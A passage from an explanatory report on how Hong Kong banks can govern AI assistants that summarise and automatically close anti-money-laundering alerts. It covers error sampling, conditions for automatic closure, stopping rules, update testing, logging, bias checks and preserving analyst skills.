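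The rest of the sample should stay random, because a bank can target only the problems it has thought of. The bank shouldn't simply add the targeted and random results together. If it finds ten errors in 100 cash-business closures and none in 300 other closures, the combined rate is 2.5%. But cash businesses make up only 400 of the 8,125 closures, so the best estimate is about 40 errors overall, or 0.49%. Even this estimate is uncertain, because finding no errors in 300 closures is compatible with as many as 77 errors among the other 7,725.

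### When to allow automatic closure

The best-documented example of automatic closure among these Hong Kong banks is at one that HKMA calls Bank B. It uses a statistical score, not a language model, to close 7% of its transaction alerts automatically, and it rechecks a sample. The closed alerts stay "dormant" for 90 days, and the system reopens them in that time if the customer meets certain conditions. Investigators save one to three hours a day.

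Bank B is only partly justified in treating its low reopening rate as a reason for confidence in the model. The sample checks are better evidence, because an alert reopens only when a condition the bank anticipated occurs. If the café's owner avoids those conditions for 90 days, a wrong closure will look like a correct one.

Other industries automate far more. The online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied normally approves orders with a fraud score below 500 without review, and these make up 82% of all orders. The retailer learns of many of its mistakes through disputed charges, but a bank that automatically closed 82% of its alerts would get hardly any such feedback.

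Reasonable conditions for letting an assistant close alerts alone would be:

- **A narrow category.** The bank defines in advance which alerts qualify, and excludes customers with earlier SARs, other recent alerts or newly opened accounts.
- **A tested error rate.** Reviewers who haven't read the summaries have rechecked enough closures in that category, and the errors stay below a limit the bank set beforehand.
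- **A way back.** The system reopens alerts when new information arrives, and the bank has enough analysts to review the whole category again.
- **Someone in charge.** A named manager can stop automatic closure without waiting for the vendor or a committee.

These conditions are based on judgement rather than an experiment. The limit on errors should depend on how much harm a missed case does, not on how many analysts are available. It may be stricter for some laundering methods than for others.

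Most Hong Kong banks may not need such conditions for language models yet. Rowena (2026) writes in *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* that few of them use autonomous agents in core detection, and that the HKMA expects supervised use to come first.

### When to withdraw it

The bank should choose its stopping rules before launch, while nobody depends on the savings. Suppose it rechecks 486 random closures a month. If 0.62% of closures are wrong, it will find three errors a month on average, but chance alone will produce seven or more in about 3% of months. A rule to stop the assistant at seven errors in a month would therefore seldom interrupt one that was working as expected.

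The same rule would be slow to catch a decline. If the error rate doubled, the bank would find seven errors in only 39% of months, and if it tripled, in 79%. Other events should therefore also pause automatic closure, at least for the affected category:

- two or more wrong closures with the same cause;
- a failed data feed, such as missing card takings;
- an untested change to the model or its instructions;
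- a new laundering method, a new product or a sudden rise in alerts.

The last item follows HKMA's 2024 guidance, which describes banks that review their monitoring systems after such events as well as every 12 to 24 months. After stopping, the bank should also reinvestigate the alerts the assistant has closed since its last good test result, because fixing the assistant will not reopen the café's earlier alerts.

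### Updates and logs

One of the Hong Kong banks runs the old and new versions of its model on the same data before switching, an approach the HKMA calls "champion-challenger". This would also work for an assistant, and people can then check the alerts on which the two versions disagree and some on which they agree.

Because a language model can give different answers to the same alert, the bank should also run the old version twice. If the old and new versions differ on 5% of alerts, but the two runs of the old version differ on 4%, the update has changed little. The bank should compare error rates for each laundering method as well as overall, because an update can fix mistakes about cafés and introduce new ones about import-export companies. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates early enough for these tests.

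To investigate a wrong closure later, the bank needs to log:

- the records the assistant received, as they stood at the time;
- the model version and instructions;
- each step the assistant took and its full output;
- what the analyst opened, changed and decided.

Reviewers need to see the agent's steps because people can't reliably catch its errors by reviewing its output alone, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues. For example, the log will show that the agent never searched the café's outgoing payments, even if a well-written summary of the deposits doesn't reveal it. The bank should include logs in its sample checks so that someone reads them.

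### Unequal errors between customer groups

An acceptable average error rate can hide unfair treatment of one group of customers. Suppose the assistant escalates 1,425 of 9,500 false alerts (15%). Of these 9,500 alerts, 500 concern customers who regularly send money to family abroad, and the assistant escalates 200 of them (40%), compared with 13.6% of the rest. Innocent customers in the first group are about three times as likely as the others to face a deeper investigation.

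To test for bias between customer groups, the bank should compare their escalation rates separately for innocent and suspicious customers. A higher overall rate in one group doesn't by itself prove bias, because that group may contain more suspicious activity. The bank should use independently reviewed cases for the comparison, because its old decisions may have been biased.

The bank can also change one detail, such as the owner's nationality or age, and see whether the recommendation changes. This test will catch direct bias but may miss the effect of facts related to that detail, such as where the customer sends money. The bank should also compare wrong closures across groups, because if the assistant wrongly closes cases more often for one group, launderers have a reason to recruit from it.

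In its 2026 report, the HKMA expects banks to be able to explain how they manage bias, declining performance and over-reliance, and boards and senior managers remain responsible. It also calls for real-time monitoring of bias, but for small groups a bank may need several months of reviewed cases to tell a real difference from chance.

### Keeping analysts able to work alone

An analyst who always starts from a summary gets little practice at deciding which records to open, and new analysts may never learn how. A bank can address both problems by having everyone take turns in the unaided group and by training new staff on raw records before they use the assistant. It can track how many suspicious cases each team finds without help to see whether skills are declining.

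The bank also needs enough people to review alerts if it turns off automatic closure. If it stopped automatically closing 8,125 alerts a month, and analysts took 20 minutes to review each one unaided, it would need about 2,700 extra hours a month, or roughly 20 full-time analysts. It could reduce this by stopping automatic closure for one category of alert at a time, or by letting analysts use summaries that are still reliable. But a bank that has already cut those 20 jobs may keep a faulty assistant running because it has nobody to do its work.
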